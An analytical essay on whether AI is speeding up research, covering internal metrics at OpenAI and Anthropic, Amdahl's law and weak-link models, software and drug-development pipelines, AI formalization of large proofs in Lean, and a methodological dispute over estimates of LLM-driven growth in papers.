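OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, but these measure activity. OpenAI's aim is better models, and it could write any amount of code without producing one. OpenAI concedes that such counts are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that even a very large increase in the amount of code written implies a much smaller research speedup. When code is easier to produce, a team can test many more ideas, but if good ideas are as rare as ever, most of the additional code goes into testing bad ones. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

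The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of progress than the amount of code they write. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but also with significant growth in the company's computing power. Researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even if they wrote all their code by hand, and OpenAI hasn't separated the two effects.

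An episode that summer suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.) Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall. Researchers seem to have found other uses for most of those chips within a week, so they probably had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run them on. In that case, agents that write code faster would mainly increase the number of experiments waiting for chips.

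Agents do seem to have shortened the wait for help when an experiment breaks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with this problem, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. More reliable infrastructure could explain some of this, but the simplest explanation is that researchers now ask an agent. A researcher who solves a problem in ten minutes instead of waiting until the next afternoon saves a lot of time, which counts of code or experiments would not measure.

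Planning has changed much less. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found growth in every category between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expects the overall pace to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks, including computing power and whichever tasks prove hardest to automate.

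### Can AI choose better experiments?

If chips are scarce, an AI that picks better experiments could help more than one that writes code faster. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this judgement in LLMs, describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment.

A direct test would have an AI design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The testers could then compare the computing power the AI used with the amount human experts needed to do equally well.

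If the coding agent stayed the same, a newer model couldn't score higher just by writing better code. The scores would then reflect how well the model chose experiments and interpreted results, which OpenAI's figures barely measure.

For a company short of chips, an AI that needed half as much computing power for experiments would be like having twice as many chips, if the gain carried over to real projects. It is far from certain that it would, because a test with ready-made tasks wouldn't cover choosing which problem to work on, and a company's own researchers know their systems much better than a recruited expert would know an unfamiliar task.

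Anthropic's Alignment Science team built TASTE, a narrower test of research taste, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The team estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest effort, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The score is weak evidence of how well a model would adjust its experiments as results came in, because nobody has carried out the proposals and the researchers' preferences may be wrong.

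### Has AI itself improved faster?

These gains should eventually make models improve faster. The usual way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

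Epoch AI had scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 a year earlier. The 20-point rise since then is about 1.4 times the usual pace. The comparison is rough because the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from about 152 to 158, and Epoch AI may have adjusted the scale between the two scores. Two strong models in one month are also too few to tell whether the index's growth rate has changed lastingly or the index has jumped once.

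Public scores leave out the models that companies use only internally. METR saw some of those at Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still support an argument for a single jump, but that the internal models make this argument hard to maintain.

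The estimate depends a good deal on method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Nobody knows whether raising the index from 160 to 170 takes as much research progress as raising it from 140 to 150, so "twice as fast" means only twice as many points per year.

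Anthropic's estimate of its research speedup was similar. In a report published in August, the company said that AI had greatly increased the pace of its research, but by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than twofold.

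### Why a faster index need not mean that AI did the research

The index has sped up before, at a time when coding agents could do very little research, so AI can't have been the main reason. Epoch AI found that the index's growth accelerated by 90 percent around April 2024, about as much as METR later found at Anthropic. Capabilities rose faster because people had found a better way to train models. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

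Benchmarks can also mislead as models approach the limit of what the tests can measure. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, which made it hard to tell how much better it was than earlier models. An apparent acceleration at that point could be a statistical artefact.

Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a large increase in training compute might explain the jump in AI capabilities in the spring of 2026. He thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

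Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence against that explanation, at least for his own company. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated this figure. If he is right, Anthropic's recent gains came mainly from better methods, which AI research aims to produce.

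But better methods can come from people too. Before a company trains a model, it runs many smaller experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Part of what he counts as algorithmic progress may therefore result from having more computing power for experiments.

Measuring algorithmic progress directly would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computing power a year later. Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace would mean a 36-fold improvement each year. The estimate predates agents doing much research, so it is a useful baseline for 2026. Public records of algorithm speed show no dramatic acceleration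 so far, but they leave out whatever companies keep secret.

Kaplan's article also discusses *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their loss curves. Unlike many test scores, loss isn't about to reach a limit, and it can forecast how strong a model will be after initial training. But it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a company could make rapid progress there, as seems to have happened in 2024, without any change in its loss.

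METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80 percent, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that share would mean that AI alone had raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation would give about 1.3 for the all-developer figure of 1.4, although METR made the guess only for Anthropic. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

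In OpenAI's interviews, its researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Spending on agents per researcher quadrupled between mid-August and October, too late to have much effect on a model released in November. If the extra agents are speeding up research, the benefit should appear mainly in models released in 2027.

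## Why a faster task makes a whole project less than equally faster

OpenAI expects its research to speed up by less than its agents' activity suggests, because some steps still take as long as before. The same is true of any project where AI speeds up only part of the work, because the rest comes to take up most of the schedule.

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an IBM mainframe designer, argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The resulting formula, Amdahl's law, also applies to a research project.

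### Amdahl's law

Let f be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, measured before AI arrives, and let s be the speedup on that share. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, the part that AI doesn't touch still takes 1 − f. The other part shrinks from f to f/s. The speedup of the whole project is therefore:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes 60 percent of a 20-month project ten times faster. Those 12 months shrink to 1.2, but the other 8 don't change, so the project takes 9.2 months, a 2.2-fold speedup. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 8 months, a 2.5-fold speedup.

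| Share of time AI speeds up (f) | Project speedup if s = 2 | If s = 10 | If s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Compressed progress requires a project to go ten times as fast, which is possible only if f, the share of the project's original time that AI speeds up, is at least 0.9. If f is exactly 0.9, AI would have to do its share instantly. If f is 0.95, AI would have to work 19 times as fast as people.

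Under this formula, the trial results imply only small speedups for whole projects. METR's returning developers had an estimated speedup of 1.22. If writing code takes up a fifth of a project's schedule, that speedup makes the whole project faster by a factor of 1.04, so a 20-month project ends about three weeks early.

Because f is a share of calendar time rather than of working hours, saving hours doesn't always shorten a project. A biologist who writes her analysis code while her mice are breeding may save forty hours with AI and still finish on the same day, because she still has to wait for the mice. Surveys that ask people how many hours they save can't show whether their projects finish sooner.

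In biomedical research f may be very low. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. Making those steps 100 times faster would shorten the project by just under 5 percent. The 5 percent is an example, not a measurement, but the slow steps that fill the rest of a project are familiar to people who work in hospitals and animal laboratories. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting patients takes years, and ethics review, data agreements between universities and peer review each add months.

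The share isn't fixed, though. Blekhman describes a startup called Capable, which announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speedup came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That seems right, but it also means a determined organisation can shorten steps that look unavoidable from inside a university. An optimist would add that AI gives people a much stronger reason to shorten them, since a slow approval takes up a larger part of the project when everything around it is fast.

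### Running more projects at once

The main reply to Amdahl's law is that it limits how soon one project ends, not how many projects a laboratory can run. Science as a whole moves at a pace that depends on how many projects finish each year:

projects finished per year = projects under way ÷ years each one takes

The rate of discovery can rise tenfold even if each project takes as long as before. An institute with ten five-year projects under way finishes two a year. If agents let the same staff run 100 at once, it finishes 20 a year.

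Whether scientists can use the time AI saves to run more projects depends on why projects have to wait. Some waits don't hold up other projects. One mouse can age in its cage while another ages in the next, so a laboratory that can afford more cages can run more studies. Other delays happen because projects compete for something scarce. Suppose an animal facility has room for 12 experiments a year and each project needs 3. The facility can support four projects a year, and before AI, the staff also had time for four. If AI makes 60 percent of their work ten times faster, they have time for almost nine, but the facility can still support only four.

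To make more discoveries, the laboratory has to obtain more of whatever is scarcest or use less of it per project. AI could help it use less by choosing better experiments, which could also ease a shortage of chips at an AI company. If each project needed two experiments instead of three, the same facility would support six projects a year instead of four.

In many fields, expert attention is the scarce input. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) suggests that someone must still understand what the AI has done, and that researchers may have no attention left for it. Peer reviewers are also short of time. *Does AI speed up research?* (futureecon and Iyer) reports that the average review now takes more than 100 days, and that over 70 percent of scholars turn down invitations because the paper falls outside their specialism. AI tools should help, because they can check a paper's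 mathematics and citations in under an hour. But they also make papers easier to write, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, shows what can happen when AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. It did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours and identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed one kind of cell for the tests but the laboratory used another because it was available and quick to work with. The reader added that in that situation laboratories will test a smaller share of the candidates, and more will depend on how well the AI ranks them. So far people have mostly judged such rankings by whether experts agree with them. Testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones would be a better check.

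Copies of the same AI can also duplicate each other's work. futureecon and Iyer describe a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. A robot picks every apple up to a certain height, and a second round doesn't get the higher ones. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. A million copies of an AI might therefore add much less than a million researchers would, unless the copies try different things. The height the robot can reach rises with each new AI model, so this is a stronger reason to doubt the gains from adding copies than the gains from waiting for better AI.

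Some work has to happen in order. If a treatment needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting two years and depending on the one before, it will take ten years however many laboratories join in. Extra laboratories could develop far more treatments in that time, but they couldn't finish any of them sooner. Parallel work can shorten such a sequence only where people had been trying options one at a time. For example, a team may save years by testing 100 candidate molecules together instead of one after another. The length of these sequences is probably the hardest limit to overcome in achieving a century of progress in a decade, and it is the limit researchers have measured least.

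### The weakest link

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law that concerns output instead of time. Most tasks in a project are *complements*, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. A surgeon who operates twice as fast needs twice as many anaesthetists and beds. When tasks are strong complements, the weakest task determines the output of the whole project.

How strongly this applies depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI multiplies the output of an early stage by A, and people at the next stage keep working as before. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

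[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the early stage's output in the next one. Suppose θ is 0.75 and the early stage's output rises tenfold. If σ is 1, meaning the inputs are neither strong complements nor easy substitutes, the next stage's output rises 5.6-fold. It rises 3.1-fold if σ is 0.5, and only 1.6-fold if σ is 0.25. As σ approaches zero, the gain disappears.

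When σ is one half, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. It also gives the economist Charles Jones's 2026 result that fully automating tasks accounting for a share s of spending can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). If AI took over tasks that absorb 60 percent of a research budget, output could rise at most 2.5-fold, however cheap and capable the AI became.

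This model holds staffing at the later stages fixed, so its estimate is too pessimistic. Programmers who no longer need to write code can spend the time reviewing it. AI could also help with the weakest link itself. futureecon and Iyer think that link is research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on, and they expect AI to take over research assistants' work long before it takes over senior researchers' judgement. They make a partial exception for fields such as mathematics, where anyone can easily verify an answer. That exception has turned out to matter a lot, because AI solved many open problems later in 2026.

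### From lines of code to finished software

Software is the best place to test the weak-link idea because programmers leave dated records at each stage of a project. They write lines of code, bundle changes into *commits*, submit commits for review as *pull requests*, and publish a *release* that people can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They compared each developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with their average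 beforehand.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | None by definition |

Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The last column counts only what the agents submitted themselves, so one can add the columns. A developer who adopted all three tools would produce about 17 times as many lines of code but 1.3 times as many releases.

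People may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software that may have real benefits, raised commits by 23 percent. Both effects are much smaller than the 109 percent gain for interactive agents, so most of that gain is probably real.

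The figure for releases is less reliable. Most developers publish no releases in a typical period, and the study had to leave those developers out. The increase averaged 20 percent but varied by tool. Releases rose 29 percent among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among users of the other two tools, with wide margins of error. The effect was still growing over the months after adoption, as one would expect if software takes time to finish, so a longer study might find a larger one. And if each release now contains more new features, counting releases understates the gain. Even with generous allowances for all of this, it is hard to get from 1.3 to anything near 17.

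Demirer and colleagues estimate from the autocomplete results that σ is about 0.25 and θ about 0.75, though they call their model highly stylised. With those values, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent after passing through the five stages between a line of code and a release. The measured gain from interactive agents is already twice that, so agents must also be helping with the later stages. The gains in files, commits and pull requests also exceed what the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. The bottleneck seems to be moving to later stages as the tools improve. Among early users of Claude Code, for example, the effect on commits rose sharply when a better model arrived in November 2025.

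After software is released, people still have to find and use it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and the long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell on all three platforms. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for new apps than before, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

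Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. One important difference between science and software is that a result can open up a field even if only a few specialists read it, while an app that hardly anyone uses has little value. But research must also be checked, judged and adopted, and in most sciences those stages are slower than in software.

### Drug development

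Developing a new medicine is close to the opposite extreme from writing code. It usually takes 10 to 15 years from the first laboratory work to approval, and most of that time is spent observing the drug's effects on animals and people.

| Stage | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Choosing a biological target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1–2 years |
| Phase 1 trial, for safety in a few dozen people | 1–2 years |
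| Phase 2 trial, for first signs of benefit in patients | 2–3 years |
| Phase 3 trial, for proof of benefit in a large group | 2–4 years |
| Review by the regulator | About 1 year |

Design is the only stage that AI has clearly shortened. If each stage takes the midpoint of its range, the whole process takes 13.5 years, including 4 for design. Making design ten times faster would cut the total to 9.9 years, a speedup of 1.36. Instant design would cut it to 9.5 years. Saving those years would help patients with a chronic disease, but a speedup of 1.4 is far below Amodei's forecast for medicine.

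The history of rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, fits this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target and design the molecule, and reported that going from target to molecule took about 18 months. It had its candidate by early 2021. The full results of a 71-patient phase 2 trial came out in mid-2025, more than four years later, and larger trials still had to follow.

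Which AI-designed drug is most advanced depends on what counts as AI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, came from a search that combined physics simulations with machine learning. Its owner, Takeda, reported success in phase 3 trials in December 2025 and was preparing to apply for approval. At that point, no regulator had approved a drug with an AI-designed molecule.

Drug approval counts can't yet show whether AI is helping drug discovery. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and work on most of them began long before LLMs existed. If the number of good drug candidates had doubled in 2025, the resulting increase in approvals would appear some time in the 2030s.

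AI could do more for medicine by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials than by designing drugs faster. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. If AI chose targets and molecules well enough to lower that to eight out of ten, the number of new drugs would double without more patients, more hospitals or shorter trials. This is the strongest reason to think that AI could transform medicine despite Amdahl's law. Whether AI improves the success rate is hard to test early, because a drug can look promising until the last large trial.

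### What cheap protein structures changed

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests what happens when a slow step in biology comes to take almost no time. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and before AlphaFold, working it out could take months or years in a laboratory. The best systems in a long-running prediction contest scored around 60 percent in the 2010s, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 percent in 2020.

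By then, scientists had determined around 170,000 protein structures by experiment over fifty years. There are now more than 200 million predicted structures, as futureecon and Iyer note. Within a year, researchers used the predictions to interpret X-ray data, design new proteins and decide which experiments were worth running. But AlphaFold did not change the laboratory work of making and testing a protein.

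Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the result "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", and Blekhman quotes the remark as typical of the field. Nobody would have done all that work without AI, as with the researcher's website in METR's example. Biologists will never need most of the structures, so the total value of the available structures grew much less than their number, which rose more than a thousandfold.

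The measured effects downstream are far smaller. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures than they otherwise would have. That is a large gain for a single tool, and it came in the laboratory step that some people had expected AlphaFold to make unnecessary. The estimate may be too high, since the most productive groups were probably quick to adopt the tool. There has not yet been a visible rise in new medicines, and the stages in the table explain why there couldn't have been one in six years.

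### Proof checking, where AI can do almost every step

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Translating an existing proof into Lean, called *formalizing* it, used to be very slow because published proofs skip steps the author considers obvious. A team of 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result about groups, using an earlier program of the same kind.

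Formalizing proofs has almost none of the bottlenecks of biology. It needs no patients or animals, a computer can reliably check the results, and a long proof can be split into thousands of pieces. The fraction of the work that can be sped up, f in Amdahl's law, is close to 1, and the recent speedups have been enormous.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Andrew Wiles had first proved the theorem in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to spend five years formalizing a less complete version. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days. A speedup that large is possible only if the steps that AI can't accelerate made up less than 0.6 percent of the original schedule. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because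 Buzzard had also promised other work and suspects that Anthropic spent more than he did.

In October the company Axiom Math finished a far longer job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

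Parallel work explains much of this speed, but the gain is limited. A group at Tsinghua University spent the first seven months of 2026 on four theorems from the same classification. 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that running independent pieces side by side made the group's system 4.2 times as fast as running them in turn. The longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels, which no number of extra agents could have worked through at the same time.

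Poor coordination also limited the agents. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built by people. Its designers organised the whole proof as a single tree of linked statements so that people and agents could work on different branches at once, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where two of the designers work.

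By November, agents no longer needed that platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with ordinary programming tools and a shared database reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, about nine times as fast as before. The agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 milestones and 47 results from the earlier proof, so their number doesn't account for the whole gain. Hardware was also an obstacle. When Anthropic put teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs stopped or had to restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

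### What people still did

People had already done the hardest part, finding the proofs. The agents followed a route through Fermat's Last Theorem that mathematicians had written up in the 1990s. The agents' argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and the smaller cases rely on a formalization that four mathematicians had completed earlier. During the run, the one researcher involved gave occasional directions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

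The classification took more human effort. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the detailed plan that the agents received at the start. Translating the proof exposed 34 notable problems in the published arguments. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in a 1986 paper was false and that the repair drew on work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts whose research underlies the classification. The repair also needed a new theorem. Few people know this material well enough to help, so their time could easily become the bottleneck if many such projects ran at once.

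Mathematicians also still have to understand a proof after it has been checked. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard writes that the Fermat formalization "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because specialists were already sure that the theorem was true. He is excited, though, because if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it could soon check new research as people write it. That would make peer review much less painful and reveal which published arguments have gaps. It would also ease the shortage of checking, one of the scarcest inputs in his field.

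Buzzard's own project continues. He still has to add basic objects from modern number theory to Lean's shared library and write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, which isn't the one Claude formalized. Claude's 13 million lines take a 96-core computer nearly 20 times as long to process as that entire library, and nobody is likely to read them all.

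## What the rise in papers shows

Papers are the easiest scientific output to count. If AI helps scientists finish projects sooner or run more at once, they should eventually publish more, but they might also publish more simply because writing has become easier. Researchers therefore disagree about how many extra papers AI has produced and what those papers are worth.

### Finding LLM users from their abstracts

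The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post publicly, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology site bioRxiv, and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

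Few researchers at the time said whether they had used an LLM, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred LLM use from word choice. They took abstracts written before 2023, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. Comparing the originals with the rewrites showed which words the model overused. The team could then estimate how much of any later abstract looked machine-written, a share they call α. They flagged an abstract when α passed a threshold.

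Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract. They measured how much each adopter's monthly preprint count changed after that date and compared this with the change among similar authors with no flagged abstracts. Because each author is compared with their own past, authors who have always written a lot don't inflate the result. The team also excluded the core AI fields, where a research boom would have raised output anyway.

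Adopters posted 36.2 percent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN. The gains were largest among people who probably write English as a second language. They ranged from 43.0 percent on arXiv to 89.3 percent on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to native language, but the pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from faster writing.

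Writing is only one stage of a project, so a gain from faster writing would be a one-time jump in output, not a lasting change in its growth rate.

### How output can seem to rise with no real effect

In May 2026, the French economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method would have found a large gain even if LLMs provided none, because it dates adoption by the first flagged paper.

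Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, regardless of how the author wrote it. An author who posts n papers in a month has at least one flagged with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each paper independently has a 10 percent chance of being flagged, an author who puts out five papers in a month has a 41 percent chance of at least one flag. An author's first flag therefore tends to fall in a month when they put out more papers than usual.

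The months before the first flag have the opposite bias. By definition they contain no flagged papers, and a month with few papers is the most likely to have none flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues use the month just before adoption as their baseline, so they start from an unusually slow month. The months after adoption aren't selected this way, so output returns to its ordinary level, and that return appears as a gain in the comparison.

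Renault and colleagues work out how large this false gain should be. If an author's papers arrive at random around a constant average of μ a month (a Poisson distribution), the baseline month averages μ(1 − p) and the later months average μ. The apparent gain is

log(μ / (μ(1 − p))) = −log(1 − p)

The author's usual output cancels, so only p matters. The logarithm is natural, and economists call its units log points. A gain of 0.10 log points is about 11 percent, and a gain of 0.36 is about 43 percent.

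| Chance that a paper gets a flag (p) | False gain from the formula, log points | As a percentage | Gain from random flags on real arXiv papers, log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 11% | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.223 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 43% | 0.44 |

At p = 0.3, the false gain alone exceeds the 36.2 percent that Kusumegi and colleagues reported for arXiv. The bias comes from waiting for the first flag, not from the detector's mistakes, so a perfect detector wouldn't remove it.

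Renault and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. Over 1,000 runs, the method produced a statistically significant gain in 99.8 percent of tests. When they assigned adoption dates at random instead, the figure was 4.9 percent, about the rate expected by chance.

They also rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv's public records, training their own version of the detector, and found an average gain of 0.36 log points. They then replaced the detector with flags unrelated to LLMs. Random flags produced an average gain of 0.30. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find", one word at a time, produced gains that averaged 0.37. The gain for "data" was 0.40, an apparent 49 percent rise in productivity after researchers used the word.

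In their last test, Renault and colleagues kept the LLM detector but moved the study period back to January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The gain shrank to 0.11 but did not disappear. They attribute the smaller gain to the detector flagging fewer papers in those years, which is what the formula predicts.

These tests show that Kusumegi and colleagues' original chart can't distinguish a real gain from a false one. They don't show that the real gain is zero, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that they do.

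### The reply, and what survives

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the bias exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result.

They object first to the placebos. People who post many papers are more likely to receive any flag, even a random one. If LLM users really did become more productive, random flags would fall disproportionately on them and partly reproduce the real gain. In their data, LLM adopters appeared among the people with placebo flags 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and the excess remained among authors with similar earlier output. This could help explain why the random flags in the table produced larger gains than the formula did. Real authors also post papers in bursts, which likely contributes by making the quiet months quieter than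 the formula assumes.

Kusumegi and colleagues then reran the comparison in several ways designed to remove the bias or measure it.

| Test | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector minus a random flag used equally often, looser threshold | 0.119 log points (0.068 to 0.169), about 13% | Adopters still choose when to start |
| The same, stricter threshold | 0.183 log points (0.121 to 0.244), about 20% | The same |
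| Control group that includes future adopters | 0.068 log points (0.053 to 0.083), about 7% | The same, and the design understates any real gain |
| Adopters' output in early 2024 against early 2022, looser threshold | 17.3% | No control group over the same period |
| The same, stricter threshold | 25.1% | The same |

The random flag in the top row marks 14.7 percent of papers, the same share as the detector, so both should produce the same false gain. The difference between them should therefore be a real gain, or an underestimate of it if the random flag also picks up some of the genuine effect.

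The control group in the third test includes people who adopt LLMs later. They have no flagged papers yet either, so their baseline months are slow for the same reason as the adopters', and the false gain cancels out. But some of them start using LLMs during the comparison. If that makes them more productive, it narrows the gap with the adopters, so Kusumegi and colleagues call 0.068 a lower bound on the association.

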